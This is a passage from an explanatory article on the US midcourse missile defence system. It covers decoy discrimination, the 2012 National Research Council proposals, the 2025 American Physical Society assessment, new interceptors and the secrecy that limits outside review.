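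The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, built its 2012 recommendations on this idea. Its committee called the existing system "early, but fragile" and found that available technology could help interceptors single out their targets, according to Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* (2012). The council acknowledged in *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) that midcourse defence must at some point deal with light but credible decoys. It still preferred to intercept in midcourse because the long flight leaves time to look again and shoot again.

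The committee proposed new interceptors and several radars with a wavelength of about 3 cm. Together, these radars and the kill vehicle's seeker would observe the objects for a long time and exchange data. The defence would fire, check the result and fire again if necessary.

The Pentagon adopted only part of the design. It built a large radar in Alaska that works at a longer wavelength and so resolves less detail. In June 2025 this radar tracked a live ICBM-type target for the first time and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the engagement, according to DVIDS's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)*. The result of a shot is also difficult to check, because the satellite sensors record the flash of a collision but were not designed to show whether the object was a warhead or a decoy.

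### The 2025 study and its critics

The American Physical Society concludes that the system's capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years, even against North Korea. The Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the society's study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). In its own test record, the agency expresses confidence in the system's "basic design, effectiveness, and operational capability".

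The 2025 study is only partly independent of the critics of 2000. Steve Fetter worked on both, one of the study's leaders was affiliated with UCS, and its account of the decoys relies on Wright. But it also quotes the most favourable official finding, in which the Pentagon's testing office concluded that GMD, with all its sensors and command systems, had demonstrated that it can defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The two sides therefore disagree less about the simplest attacks than their headlines suggest. They differ on whether North Korea would limit itself to such simple countermeasures.

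New interceptors may let the defence attack more objects before they make it better at telling warheads from decoys. The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so one rocket could attack several objects. If four interceptors carried three kill vehicles each, they could cover all ten objects in the example and raise the chance of success from 32% to at least 80%. Motor problems delayed the interceptor by 18 months (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026), and Lockheed Martin now aims to field it by 2030 (ExecutiveBiz, *Lockheed Martin Completes NGI Second-Stage Motor Burst Test*, 2026). The first large tests of Golden Dome, the much broader missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025, focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*,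 2026).

### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can verify that a balloon and a warhead fall together in a vacuum and that a distant warhead fills less than one pixel, but they can't verify how different real warheads and decoys look to the current seeker, because the measurements and reference data are secret. The most detailed public figures come from the dispute over the 1997 test. For the 2014 and 2017 tests, Wright had to work largely from official videos. It isn't public whether any test has used a tumbling warhead, or which countermeasures North Korea has built.

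The agency has good reason for secrecy, since a list of the features that the seeker relies on would tell an attacker what to imitate. Because of that secrecy, the agency may have solved more of the problem than its critics know, or less than its statements imply. Official reviewers have also had trouble getting information. GAO waited about four months for key documents on the 1997 test. The 2012 committee "could not find anyone" at the agency who could explain much of its past research on countermeasures, according to Arms Control Today's *Report Critiques U.S. Missile Defense*. The agency developed its own threat models for its simulations, and the American Physical Society notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not validated them.
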